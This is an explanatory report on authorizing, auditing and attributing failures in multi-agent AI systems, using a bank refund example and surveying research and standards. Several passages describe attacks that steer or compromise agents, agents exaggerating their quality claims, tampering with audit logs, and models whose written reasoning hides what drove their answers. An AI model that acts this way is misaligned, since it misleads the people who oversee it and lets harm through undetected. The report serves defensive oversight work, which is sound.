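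The signature is the main difference from the refund example, where the bank's server vouches for everything. If the refunds manager later disputes what she allowed, the bank can produce a document she signed. South and colleagues also argue that outsiders would have less need to rely on apparent authority if they could check an agent's actual authority.

How credentials describe an agent's abilities also matters. In one example, a text-only agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as having a physician's full abilities and gives it every record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can't process the video, so it bases its recommendation on the text alone and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the credentials had stated the agent's limits, the portal could have sent the video to a human for review.

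South and colleagues are cautious about writing permissions in plain language. Ordinary software can reliably enforce a rule that an agent may read one folder and not another, but "don't reveal sensitive data" means different things in different contexts. They suggest that an AI model translate such instructions into formal rules, that a person review the rules, and that ordinary software enforce them. When one agent passes work to another company's agent, the receiving agent would reply with its own formal interpretation of the limits, such as read-only access to two columns of a transactions dataset. The person or the first agent would approve that interpretation, and the system would log it.

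This would have suited the handoff to the vendor, whose systems may name things differently from the bank's. But a reviewer can miss an error in a long list of rules, and the bank would still depend on the vendor's software to enforce them. South and colleagues acknowledge both problems and leave how reliably models do the translation to later work. They also warn that an identity provider could track which services each agent visits.

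### What frameworks and standards leave out

Tokens help only if something outside the AI model checks them. In *Delegation Without Trust* (August 31, 2026), Dantuluri and Sundi examined how far common agent software meets that condition. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product that controls what agents can do, so they have a commercial interest in finding gaps.

The threat model assumes that an attacker controls everything the agent's model produces. A system passes if the agent still can't exceed the authority delegated to it. The threat model covers four threats: an attacker may steer an agent into misusing authority it legitimately holds, reuse a stolen token elsewhere, get an agent to acquire permissions its task doesn't need, or take over a sub-agent that holds too much power.

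Researchers examined LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three software kits for building agents, and the authorization rules of MCP. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification. By default, the three kits stopped none of the threats and met none of the researchers' eight security requirements. MCP did somewhat better. It ties each token to one server, which makes a stolen token less useful, but it doesn't narrow authority from one agent to the next.

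The kits don't claim to control authorization, so this result is less damning than it sounds. But a bank that builds on one has to add the controls itself. Mellafe Zuvic reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph in an independent audit that Dantuluri and Sundi cite.

They also checked nine standards against the same requirements. Besides OAuth 2.1, token exchange and MCP's rules, the list includes OpenID Connect, which adds login information to OAuth, and SPIFFE/SPIRE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities. Mutual TLS and DPoP tie a token to its rightful holder. Macaroons and Biscuit are token formats that let a holder add restrictions but never remove them. The table shows how many of the nine they judged to meet each requirement.

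| Requirement | Standards that fully meet it | Standards that partly meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace authority back to a person | 3 | 4 |
| Narrow authority at every handoff | 2 | 2 |
| Make a stolen token useless elsewhere | 3 | 3 |
| Issue short-lived credentials | 5 | 2 |
| Replace keys automatically | 1 | 0 |
| Spread a revocation promptly | 0 | 4 |
| Keep a complete, tamper-evident audit trail | 0 | 5 |
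| Decide outside the AI model | 3 | 1 |

No standard meets all eight requirements, and none fully covers revocation or the audit trail, which a supervisor investigating an incident is likely to ask about first. The counts are based on two people's reading of the specifications, and they rate MCP inconsistently. When comparing frameworks, they give MCP partial credit for replacing keys and revoking access but none for its audit trail. When comparing standards, they do the reverse.

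Dantuluri and Sundi argue that the parts exist but nobody has combined them for agents that delegate to other agents. They built a broker that combines them in about 160 lines of Python. It sits between agents and tools, issues a narrower token at each handoff, ties the token to the receiving agent's program and checks every tool call. They compared it with a deliberately ordinary setup in which all agents share one broad credential and the model decides what is allowed.

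The broker stopped all four threats, each of which succeeded against the ordinary setup. It also withstood 11 direct attacks on its design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 available actions with the shared credential but only 1.5 on average through the broker. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, far less time than a model needs to produce an answer.

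The large gap between 8,100 and 1.5 reflects the size chosen for the artificial environment, and a larger environment would have widened it. The more useful finding, as the paper says, is that a sub-agent's reach depended on its task and not on how many systems the firm had. The tests involved no live AI model and none of the agent kits, and outsiders can't repeat them because the code has not been released. One further attack worked as the paper had predicted. Someone who could pass as the victim's program could use its stolen token, so the broker is only as good as the system that identifies each program.

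Many deployments fall far short of this standard. Zhou and colleagues, cited by Dantuluri and Sundi, surveyed 7,973 live MCP servers and found that more than 40% offered tools with no authentication. They also tested 119 of the servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

### Can an agent vouch for its own quality?

Sub-agents' operators write the agent cards that help an orchestrating agent choose a sub-agent. A signature on a card would prove who wrote it, but its claims might still be exaggerated.

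Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated what happens when agents exaggerate their quality. Ten agents had true quality scores between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their scores almost honestly, and three added 0.35 to 0.45, which put their claims above everyone else's. Prakash assigned 100 tasks by each of three methods. Picking agents at random gave an average quality of 0.68, and picking by true quality gave 0.95. Picking the highest claimed score gave 0.55, because every task went to an exaggerator.

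The 0.95 figure assumes a perfect outside assessment, which no bank will have. The result for self-reported scores also depends on how many agents exaggerate and by how much. Trusting those scores did worse than choosing at random in only 10 of 36 variations, mostly those where at least 30% of agents exaggerated substantially. In the other 26, the scores were still of some use.

A small test with real models weakly supports the same conclusion. Prakash used two Claude models and a third version that was told to give very short answers and claimed the highest score. On ten tasks, choosing models by their claims averaged 8.90 out of 10, while choosing at random and choosing by verified quality both averaged 9.30. One of the tested models was also the judge.

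The practical proposal is more convincing than the experiments. Prakash would label each quality claim by whether it came from the agent itself, measurements during use, a trusted third party, or an outside benchmark. The orchestrating agent could then ignore claims that nobody had checked. No established system issues such attestations yet, but a bank could measure quality itself by comparing a sample of the vendor's figures with the merchants' records each week. It would soon have a better score than any on the card.

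### Where the standards stand

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is leading the main US government effort. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) proposed a project to show how existing standards could apply to agents, with MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE among the candidates. They asked how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, how to keep its permissions to a minimum when nobody can predict what it will need, and how to link its actions to a human's approval.

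*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* explains that the center has since published a summary of them and now takes comments continuously. The center plans a practice guide with worked examples but has not published one. The initial project leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, so it should help a bank with its own service and payments agents but may offer less for an unfamiliar agent that the vendor brings in.

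The technical rules come largely from the IETF. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026), a standards specialist, reports that agent identity came up at the IETF's latest meeting, in San Francisco, both in the groups responsible for OAuth and for program identities and in an exploratory session on delegation and traceability. Flanagan thinks that little of the discussion was new and that agents mostly expose old, half-solved problems at greater speed and scale.

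Compliance teams should be careful with vendors who say they follow an IETF draft. Flanagan (2026) warns in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the OAuth group is discussing proposals at very different stages, and that discussing a proposal doesn't mean the group has accepted it. One example, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), is an individual's proposal for a consistent way to name delegated agents across several kinds of token. The version McGuinness published in April had an expiry date of November 1. RFC 8693, by contrast, is an approved standard that a bank can use now.

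### What a valid token does not show

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack authority for a particular request. It argues that systems should check each action when the agent attempts it, instead of granting broad trust at the start. The $500 cap works this way and catches the $4,800 payment.

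But a request can fall within the agent's authority and still be a mistake or deliberate misuse. Suppose the customer paid $48 and the merchant's system shows $480. The payments agent's token is valid and the amount is under the cap, so every check succeeds and the bank pays $432 too much. If someone tricks the service agent into refunding a purchase that nobody disputed, a token that covers any refund up to $500 will allow that too. Narrower tokens reduce the possible loss, but an attacker who stays within their limits can still do harm. According to Enterprise Security Tech, US and partner cybersecurity agencies warn in their guidance that compromised agents with excessive permissions can approve payments while looking legitimate in the audit logs.

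People who must approve every payment can get so many requests that they stop reading them. NIST compares this to attacks in which criminals send login prompts to an employee's phone until she taps "approve" to make them stop. An approval given that way records who approved the payment but doesn't show that she considered it. The bank would do better to ask the refunds manager only about unusual cases, such as a refund that doesn't match the disputed amount, and to show her both figures.

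If the bank later has to explain the $480 refund, the token will show that the manager allowed refunds of that size and that the payments agent acted for her. To find out why the agents settled on $480, an investigator would need the vendor's reply, the merchant's records and the service agent's instruction to pay.

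## How an audit trail is built across several agents

The vendor's reply, the merchant's records and the instruction to pay are in different systems, and the bank owns only some of those systems. An audit trail has to link these records and show any later changes to them.

Ordinary logs rarely link a payment to the request, approvals and handoffs that led to it, as Kühlewind and Birkholz observe in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026).

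### What one record should contain

Ten fields cover most of what an investigator needs. Here they are for the $4,800 payment, with invented details where the example has none so far.

| Field | Entry for the $4,800 payment |
|---|---|
| Time | December 3, 2026, 14:03:07.412 UTC |
| Agent and version | Payments agent 3.2, and the AI model it ran on |
| Principal | The bank, through its refunds manager |
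| Parent task | Refund ordered by the service agent |
| Authority relied on | The payments agent's own limit of $10,000 |
| Input | Amount of 4,800, from the vendor's reply |
| Action | Transfer to the customer's account |
| Result | Sent |
| Policy in force | Payment rules, version 12 |
| Human approval | None required |

The authority entry shows the bank's mistake, which was that the payments agent applied its own limit instead of the service agent's $500 limit. If the agent used an access token, the record should contain a reference to the token rather than the token itself, because anyone who read the log could reuse the token until it expired.

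The parent task and the input need separate entries because they can come from different sources. The service agent ordered the refund, but the figure came from the vendor. Surapani and colleagues describe a system called PCAS that records such dependencies as each step runs, so that an investigator can find out what caused an action as well as what happened.

Two detailed draft formats each omit some of these fields. Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample record of an action includes the principal, the preceding event and the authority, but has no field for the result or the agent's version. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) requires the version and the result but not the principal. Its "parent" field points only to the previous entry in the same log, which may be unrelated to who assigned the task.

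Sharif gives better guidance on when to write a record. For payments by high-risk systems, he requires a record before the action that states whether the system authorized it, and expects another afterwards with the result. A record written only afterwards documents the payment but can't prove that a check came first. Likewise, if a bank logs a blocked payment an hour later, the entry is poor evidence that the block worked.

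For a human approval, the record should also include what the refunds manager saw on her screen, because her name and the time of approval don't show that she considered the payment.

### Linking records held by different firms

When the customer opens the dispute, the bank can create a trace identifier, a random string that identifies this job. The service agent sends it with every request. Each agent that receives the identifier copies it into its own records and includes it with any work it delegates.

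Kühlewind and Birkholz pair the trace identifier with a reference to the event that led to the current one. An investigator can use the identifier to collect all the records about the refund, and the references to arrange them as a tree, with the dispute at the root and a branch for each handoff. Each firm keeps its own records and searches them for the identifier when an authorized person asks, so no central system has to watch the agents.

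Web engineers already use a similar method, the W3C's Trace Context standard, to follow a request through many programs. Kühlewind and Birkholz think it could serve as a basis, but it would need additions for the agent's identity, the delegation chain and the permissions in force.

If the vendor's agent leaves out the identifier when it asks a third company to read the merchant's records, nothing in the third company's own records links them to the bank's refund, however complete they are. The vendor could try to match them by time and amount. That might work when there are few requests, but not when the vendor sends hundreds of similar ones a minute on behalf of fifty banks. The bank then can't trace the third company's work or anything it delegated further, and has no contract that would let it demand a search.

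The bank's software can refuse any reply that doesn't return the identifier. A returned identifier shows that the vendor received it, but not that the vendor passed it on, so the bank also needs a contract term requiring the vendor to pass it on.

Few firms seem able to follow the chain back to a person. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, an identity software company, in which 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. That figure is low, even allowing for the strictness of "all" and Strata's interest in selling a remedy. Surapani and colleagues consider a call with valid credentials that can't be traced to a person more dangerous than one with no credentials, because it looks legitimate.

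Some violations are visible only when the agents' logs are combined. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes a financial firm that must keep its advisers, who know about pending deals, apart from its traders. The advisory agent reads about a deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent, whose answer contains related information. The advisory agent now holds information from both sides, although each agent stayed within its permissions and neither log looks wrong on its own.

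### The hash chain

A bank also has to show that nobody has edited the records. The usual method is a hash chain, in which each record's hash depends on the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || r(i))

Here r(i) is the i-th record, H is the hash function, the two bars mean "joined to", and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Real systems mostly use SHA-256, whose output takes 64 characters to write. A toy version is easier to follow. It starts from 0 and, for each record, multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the amount in the record, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997.

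| Record | Original hash | Hash after someone changes the vendor's figure to 480 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer disputes 480 | 480 | 480 |
| 2. Vendor's agent returns 4,800 | 184 | 849 |
| 3. Payments agent accepts a refund of 4,800 | 106 | 773 |
| 4. Payment system sends 4,800 | 557 | 241 |

An auditor recalculates the hashes from the first record onward and compares them with the stored ones. The mismatch starts at record 2 and continues to the end, although nobody changed records 3 and 4. Tampering is easy to hide with the toy function, since a vendor's figure of 3,803 would also give 184. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a substitute record with the same hash.

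Both parties must write a record in exactly the same form before hashing it, because even reordering the fields changes the hash. Sharif therefore prescribes a standard form.

Someone who controls the whole log can alter it and still leave a valid chain. She can change record 2, recalculate the hashes from there on and store the new ones. The chain then ends in 241 instead of 557 and passes every check, so only someone who had kept the old value would notice. She could also delete record 4, because the first three records form a valid chain by themselves. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) states that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, but this holds only if the auditor has the latest hash from somewhere else.

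The bank should therefore store the latest hash outside its control at regular intervals. It can send the hash to an outside time-stamping authority, which signs it together with the time, or leave a copy with the vendor. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest a transparency log, an append-only register that returns a signed receipt for each entry. If someone later rewrote the records, their hash would no longer match the outside copy. If the bank deposits a hash every hour, an insider can still rewrite up to the last hour of records, so the bank may want to deposit a hash for each large payment.

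### Records that are missing or false from the start

Suppose the vendor's agent returned 4,800 but the vendor logged 480. The vendor's chain will pass every check, because nobody changed the entry after writing it. An outside timestamp would show only that the entry existed by a certain time, not that it was accurate. That would still leave the vendor less time to invent a story after the bank complains.

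Having the bank record each reply as it arrives helps more, because an investigator can compare the two firms' records of the same message and will know that one is wrong if they disagree. If the vendor also signed its reply, the bank can produce the signed copy showing 4,800 and prove which record is correct.

Both drafts apply the same reasoning to agents. Kühlewind and Birkholz want the service that carries out a request to record what it received, regardless of what the agent reports having sent. Sharif prefers that a separate component write the log, such as a gateway that the agent's traffic passes through. A gateway that the bank runs is independent of the agent but not of the bank, so an outsider may still want the vendor's version. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with operators who all collude.

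Missing records are probably a more common problem than false ones, and small gaps add up over a long chain. If the agents record each handoff with probability 0.98, independently of the others, they record all ten handoffs in a task with probability

0.98^10 ≈ 0.82

Of 1,000 such tasks, about 183 would have at least one gap in their records. To get complete records for 99% of tasks, the agents would have to record about 99.9% of handoffs.

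It is cheaper to have both the sender and the receiver record each handoff. If each independently fails to record 2% of handoffs, both miss a given handoff with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. The chance that all ten handoffs in a task appear in at least one log is then 0.9996^10, or about 0.996, so about 4 tasks in 1,000 would have a gap. This is a good reason for each firm to keep its own records, as long as the trace identifier reaches both.

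In practice, failures are rarely independent. If the missing 2% came entirely from tasks that lost all their records, 980 of the 1,000 tasks would have complete records and the other 20 would have none. Those 20 might well be the ones an investigator cares about, since the same crash can cause an error and destroy the record of it. Sharif's format has an agent note the gap when it restarts after a crash, and a session should normally close with a count of its records. These measures can reveal that records are missing but can't restore them.

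### Who approved the agent in the first place

Even a full record of the refund would not show why the payments agent had a $10,000 limit or who decided to use the vendor. Ojewale and colleagues, three computer scientists at Brown University, focus on such questions in a framework published in January 2026. In one of their invented cases, a bank's mortgage assistant steers a customer toward an unsuitable loan. Months later, the bank has to find out which version of the model was in use, what instructions and settings it had, and who had approved it. In many firms, this information is scattered across configuration files, developers' tools and email threads.

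The framework has three layers:

1. Small pieces of software report events such as training, testing, deployment and changes of settings.
2. An append-only store links the events in a hash chain.
3. Auditors' tools check the chain and pick out, for example, everything that happened to one model between two dates.

The trail also records human decisions. The entry for an approval, or a waiver of a normal control, includes its owner's name, the reason, the systems it covers and any conditions. In the refund case, an investigator could see who had allowed payments of up to $10,000 and whether anyone had objected. If the vendor took part, she could also see whether it had changed its model the week before. The framework lets a company share a signed reference to an event, with a few harmless details such as a version number and a hash, while keeping the underlying data private.

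The audit trail has been tested only through a small open-source Python library that connects to common training and serving software and writes a chained log. Ojewale and colleagues publish a short sample of its output and describe the overhead as modest, but they report no measurements of speed or storage. They also didn't test whether investigators reconstruct events better with the trail than without it. The library shows that a firm can add such a layer without rebuilding its systems, but it isn't evidence that the trail works in an investigation.

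For agent networks, the main omission is delegation. The core fields identify the system, actor, model, dataset and deployment, but not the principal or the parent task. A firm could put those in the free-form "details" field, but another firm would probably record them differently, which would make the two trails hard to join. Ojewale and colleagues accept that systems with several components will need synchronized formats. A bank could use their approach for approvals and version changes, and one closer to Kühlewind and Birkholz's for handoffs.

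### Where the standards stand

There is no agreed format for agents' audit records. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and it lapses after six months unless its author renews it. Sharif's current draft is dated August 19, 2026, and Kühlewind and Birkholz's is dated September 7. Both are individual proposals that the IETF has not endorsed.

Kühlewind and Birkholz tried to start a formal group at the IETF and circulated a proposed charter in May. The charter covered record formats and ways to carry trace information between firms, and left auditing policy to others. A Microsoft engineer also backed their request for a session, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026). The request's history shows that the IETF declined it on July 6. The two have since revised their draft and are continuing the work without a group.

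Several proposals now cover parts of the audit trail. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for an agent's messages and tool calls. *vCon Agent Session* (McCarthy-Howe, 2026) would carry such data in vCon, an existing format for recorded conversations. *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026) proposes a log of agents' identities that the audited party can't forge, and *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a package of evidence for regulators. One version of the first proposal has an expiry date of August 29, and the spring versions of the other three had expiry dates in late November. A bank that builds its records now should keep each field separate so that it can convert them to whichever format is adopted.

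The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are further along with ISO/IEC 24970, a logging standard for all kinds of AI systems. Voting on the draft closed on February 11, 2026 (ISS, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*). By June it had reached the final-draft stage, while a related European standard, prEN 18229-1, was still out for comment (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives June 14, 2027 as the publication date for the European version.

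According to StandICT.eu's summary, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use with a risk management system. The summary doesn't mention handoffs between agents, which are the hardest part of a multi-firm audit trail, so the standard may not cover them.

Sharif claims that his format fits ISO/IEC 24970, but he wrongly describes that standard as covering the life cycle of AI systems. He also says that EU logging duties start in August 2026, but lawmakers have since postponed them. A compliance team should check his mapping to laws and standards before relying on it.

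### Does an agent's stated reasoning explain what it did?

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, but a bank can't assume that this text explains the action, even if it is signed. Birkholz and colleagues' format has room for such text, and in slides for an IETF meeting they promise cryptographic proof that recorded behavior is actual behavior. A signature can establish that the text is the one the signer recorded, but not that it describes what led the model to act, because the model generates its reasoning in much the same way as the rest of its output.

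Ojewale and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Turpin and others on this problem, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment, the researchers arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. The models tended to follow the pattern, even when it led to wrong answers, and wrote explanations that didn't mention it. Newer models may explain their answers more accurately, but an investigator can't assume that they do.

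An agent's stated reasoning is still useful as a lead. Suppose the service agent wrote that the vendor's 4,800 matched the disputed amount, but the customer disputed $480. The statement is false, and if the log contains no request to the disputes system, the agent probably never checked the amount. The investigator learns this by comparing the text with other records, and would learn very little from the text alone.

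Rerunning the agent gives better evidence. The bank can give the same version the same inputs, change only the disputed amount, and see whether the agent still orders $4,800. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent may take different steps on different runs of the same task, so one rerun proves little and the bank may need dozens. The bank can rerun the agent this way only if it kept the inputs and the exact version. Sharif's format stores only a hash of the reasoning, which lets the bank prove that a saved text is genuine but doesn't save the text itself.

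A similar limit applies to people. Surapani and colleagues think it is possible to prove that the holder of a key signed something. They consider it an open problem to prove that a person understood and intended the result, and they don't think more cryptography will solve it.

### Detailed records and personal data

The records most useful to an investigator are also the most sensitive. To rerun the service agent, the bank needs the customer's message, account details and purchases, and a hospital would need patients' notes. Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log is a valuable target for attackers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires firms to limit the personal data they keep and to erase it on request unless an exception applies, such as a legal duty to keep the record.

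Erasing a record from a hash chain is difficult because the deletion looks the same as tampering. Sharif's solution is to replace the record with a "tombstone", an entry that keeps the record's identifier, time and original hash so that the checking software accepts the break. But someone could use a tombstone to hide an embarrassing record by calling the deletion a privacy request, so the bank would need separate evidence that a customer had asked for it.

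Two-tier storage avoids most of this, and the main proposals all include a version of it. Ojewale and colleagues put hashes and redacted summaries in the trail and keep fuller logs elsewhere under stricter access. Sharif bans raw inputs and outputs from the trail, and Kühlewind and Birkholz want formats that let a firm register only the hash of a conversation. The bank could then keep the trail for, say, seven years and the contents for two, and could erase a customer's message without altering the chain. At an IETF meeting in July, slides on the vCon proposal described a more selective version, in which a firm removes one reasoning entry that contains personal data and keeps the rest.

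Sharif's claim that nobody can recover the data from the hashes is reasonable for a long message but wrong for a short one. There are only a million amounts between one cent and $10,000, so a computer can hash them all in about a second and look for a match. The bank can prevent this by adding a long random value to each item before hashing it, and storing that value with the contents. If it later erases both, nobody can guess the amount from the hash. But the bank can then no longer use the hash to check the vendor's copy, so it should settle any dispute over the $4,800 before it erases anything.

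Even a trail without contents reveals a good deal. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that a trace identifier lets firms connect a person's activity across the services their agents use, and that registering a record discloses that something happened at that time. They suggest encrypting the identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it, or using a different one for each pair of firms. Separate identifiers protect the customer better, but someone must keep a list that matches them, and an investigator who can't get that list has to link records by comparing times and amounts.

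## Finding the agent that caused a failure

Suppose the bank has complete and consistent records of the $4,800 refund. The merchant's system held 480, and the vendor's agent misread it as 4,800. The service agent received that figure and ordered the refund without comparing it with the customer's claim for $480. The payments agent then sent the money without questioning the amount. The bank can't determine from these records which agent caused the overpayment, because any of the three could have prevented it.

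Failure attribution is researchers' term for identifying the agent and the step that made a task fail. They test attribution methods on failed runs in which people or software have already identified the cause. They measure agent accuracy, the share of runs in which a method identifies the right agent, and step accuracy, the share in which it identifies the exact step. Identifying the step is harder because one agent may act dozens of times in a run.

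Even experts who read the same complete log often disagree about which steps were faulty. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) describes a study in which three AI specialists marked the faulty steps in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one specialist marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and just one marked 56.1%. The specialists had different ideas of what the agents should have done. For example, one expected the agents to start with a web search, while another thought it acceptable to start by writing code.

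An agent can also carry on after a bad decision whose effects appear many steps later, whereas an ordinary program often stops with an error message at the point of failure (*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026). *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI travel agents that recorded a nightly hotel price as the price for two nights. A later check corrected a different error in the budget but left the hotel cost unchanged. Across the benchmark's 1,140 failed runs, the original error came a median of 48 steps before the end. When two people labeled the same run, they chose the same step as the original error in only 40.3% of pairs.

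### Two definitions of the decisive step

Most researchers look for a single decisive step, but they define it in two ways. Under the earliest-mistake definition, which most benchmarks use, it is the first step whose correction would have saved the task. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, express this as a formula, which in simplified form is

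t* = min{ t : correcting step t turns the failure into a success }

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the point of no return, the first step after which nothing could have saved the task:

t* = min{ t : every possible continuation after step t fails }

They also consider each agent's job. If a later agent is supposed to check for errors, the task remains recoverable until that agent misses the error, so the missed check is the decisive step.

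The two definitions can blame any of the three agents for the refund:

| Definition | Culprit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest mistake | Vendor's agent | If it had returned 480, the bank would have paid the right sum |
| Point of no return, if the payments agent is supposed to query odd amounts | Payments agent | It could have stopped the payment until the moment it sent the money |
| Point of no return, if the payments agent pays any order within its limit | Service agent | Once it gave the order, nothing would have stopped the payment |

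The sequence of events is the same in all three rows. To choose between the last two, an investigator has to know what job the bank gave the payments agent, which may be recorded only in the agent's instructions or design documents.

Under the earliest-mistake definition, the vendor's agent is the culprit only because it acted first, since correcting any of the three steps would have prevented the overpayment. This convention gives researchers one answer per run, but it gives little indication of which error mattered most. *DCFA* (2026) defends searching for a single decisive error rather than every error, on the grounds that the decisive error is the most useful point for a repair. This is doubtful for the bank, which can't repair the vendor's agent. It can repair the other two agents, which would otherwise let the next wrong figure through.

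### The first tests in 2025

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, an early benchmark for automated failure attribution. It contains 184 failed runs, 126 from teams of agents assembled by software and 58 from a team designed by people. The tasks are general assistant work, such as finding facts on the web and combining them. Experts discussed the runs over several rounds until they agreed on which agent and step caused each failure.

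The study tried three ways of using an AI model as the judge:

- The model reads the whole log at once and names the culprit.
- It reads one step at a time and stops when it thinks it has found the error.
- It decides which half of the log contains the error, then splits that half again until one step is left.

Chen and colleagues found that the judge, when given the whole log, named the right agent in 51.1% to 54.3% of runs and the right step in 12.5% to 13.5%. It named the right step more often when it read the log step by step. Liao and colleagues compared three methods without giving them the correct answers to the tasks. In runs from automatically assembled teams, all three found the right step 15.9% to 17.8% of the time, less often than random guessing (19.1%).

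### What fuller logs and trained models changed

Chen and colleagues blame part of this on the logs. Who&When records each agent's outputs but not its inputs, and they found that at least 21% of its failures can't be reliably attributed from the outputs alone. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three agent systems and also records each agent's inputs and instructions, the tool outputs and the system's design.

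The best log-reading method tested used a model that could look up individual steps. It identified the correct agent 65.9% of the time and the correct step 30.3% of the time. Without the inputs and the design information, those figures fell to about 54% and 17%. In the refund example, a log that omits inputs and contains only the service agent's order wouldn't show whether the agent ignored the $480 claim or never received it.

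Those scores also fell, to 59.1% and 26.1%, when the judge wasn't given the correct answer to each task. A bank can usually work out the right refund afterwards, but a hospital reviewing a treatment recommendation may have no agreed answer to compare it with. The method was also worse at finding early errors. In Magentic-One, the team with a fixed design, it located only 8% of decisive steps in the early phase of a run, compared with 52% in the late phase.

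*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trains a small specialized model instead of prompting a general one. The model examines the steps before and after an action separately, because earlier steps help show whether the action was reasonable and later ones show its effects. It also builds a profile of each agent from all its actions and uses the profile to reassess each step. It then estimates the probability that each agent and each step was at fault.

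ASCon has the best overall result so far, with 81.0% agent accuracy and 63.3% step accuracy. Jiang and colleagues trained it on 3,208 runs and tested it on 790 others from the same dataset, TracerTraj, which covers coding, mathematics and general agent tasks. The next-best method scored 75.2% and 52.7%.

The dataset explains much of this success. *AgenTracer* labeled TracerTraj automatically, by replaying runs with changes and by planting errors, so ASCon was trained on the kinds of errors it later had to find. On Who&When, without further training, it scored only 45.7% and 20.1%. It had still learned something general. When Jiang and colleagues gave its predictions as hints to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, that model's step accuracy on Who&When rose from 22.3% to 43.5%.

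In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (October 2026) examined whether models lack the information to find the faulty step or fail to use it when they answer. They studied seven small open models with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that here predicted the faulty step from a model's internal activity. On the automatically assembled teams in Who&When, the largest model found the right step in at most 14.3% of runs when asked, while a probe of the same model found it in 47.6%.

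A second technique, "grafting", locates the parts of the model that tend to focus on the faulty step and strengthens their influence on its answer. This raised the same model's step accuracy to 30.2%. The result suggests that models contain more useful information than their answers show, but the comparison isn't quite even. The probes learned from labeled runs, and grafting used labels to choose which parts to connect, whereas the prompted models had no labels. Both techniques also need access to a model's internals, which a bank won't have for most commercial models.

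Zheng and colleagues also asked larger commercial models directly which agent and which step caused each failure. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 23 of the 28 runs they tested from the human-designed team (82.1%), but the right step in only 10 (35.7%). A single run therefore changes either score by almost four percentage points.

### The best results on each benchmark

Two other methods do better than ASCon on Who&When. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and works backward through handoffs and repeated details. In the refund, the figure 4,800 appears in the vendor's reply, the service agent's order and the payment, so this approach could pick those three records out of a very long log. CoLFA's judge had the correct answers in the Who&When test. Liao and colleagues' method, which tries to separate the original error from later steps that only pass it on,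 did almost as well without them, scoring about 69% for agents and 45% for steps across the whole benchmark.

| Benchmark | Failed runs tested | Who identified the culprit | Best agent accuracy | Best step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracerTraj | 790 | Software | 81.0% (Jiang and colleagues) | 63.3% (Jiang and colleagues) |
| Who&When | 184 | People | 69.6% (Luo and colleagues) | 46.7% (Luo and colleagues) |
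| TraceElephant | 220 | People | 66.7% (Chen and colleagues) | 33.3% (Chen and colleagues) |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | People | 54.2% (Luo and colleagues) | 24.1% (Zhang and colleagues) |

The benchmarks differ in tasks, length and definitions, so the table can't show why scores fall from top to bottom. The agent scores can also make a method look better than it is. On LongRCA Bench, always blaming the agent most often at fault for each type of task would be right 40.3% of the time, without reading any logs.

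### Replaying the failure

The bank can test a suspected cause by replaying the job with one step corrected, much as it would rerun an agent to check its stated reasoning. It can do this without the vendor's help, in a test copy of its own systems. It can feed in the vendor's recorded reply of 4,800 to test its own two agents, then change the reply to 480 to see what difference the vendor's error made.

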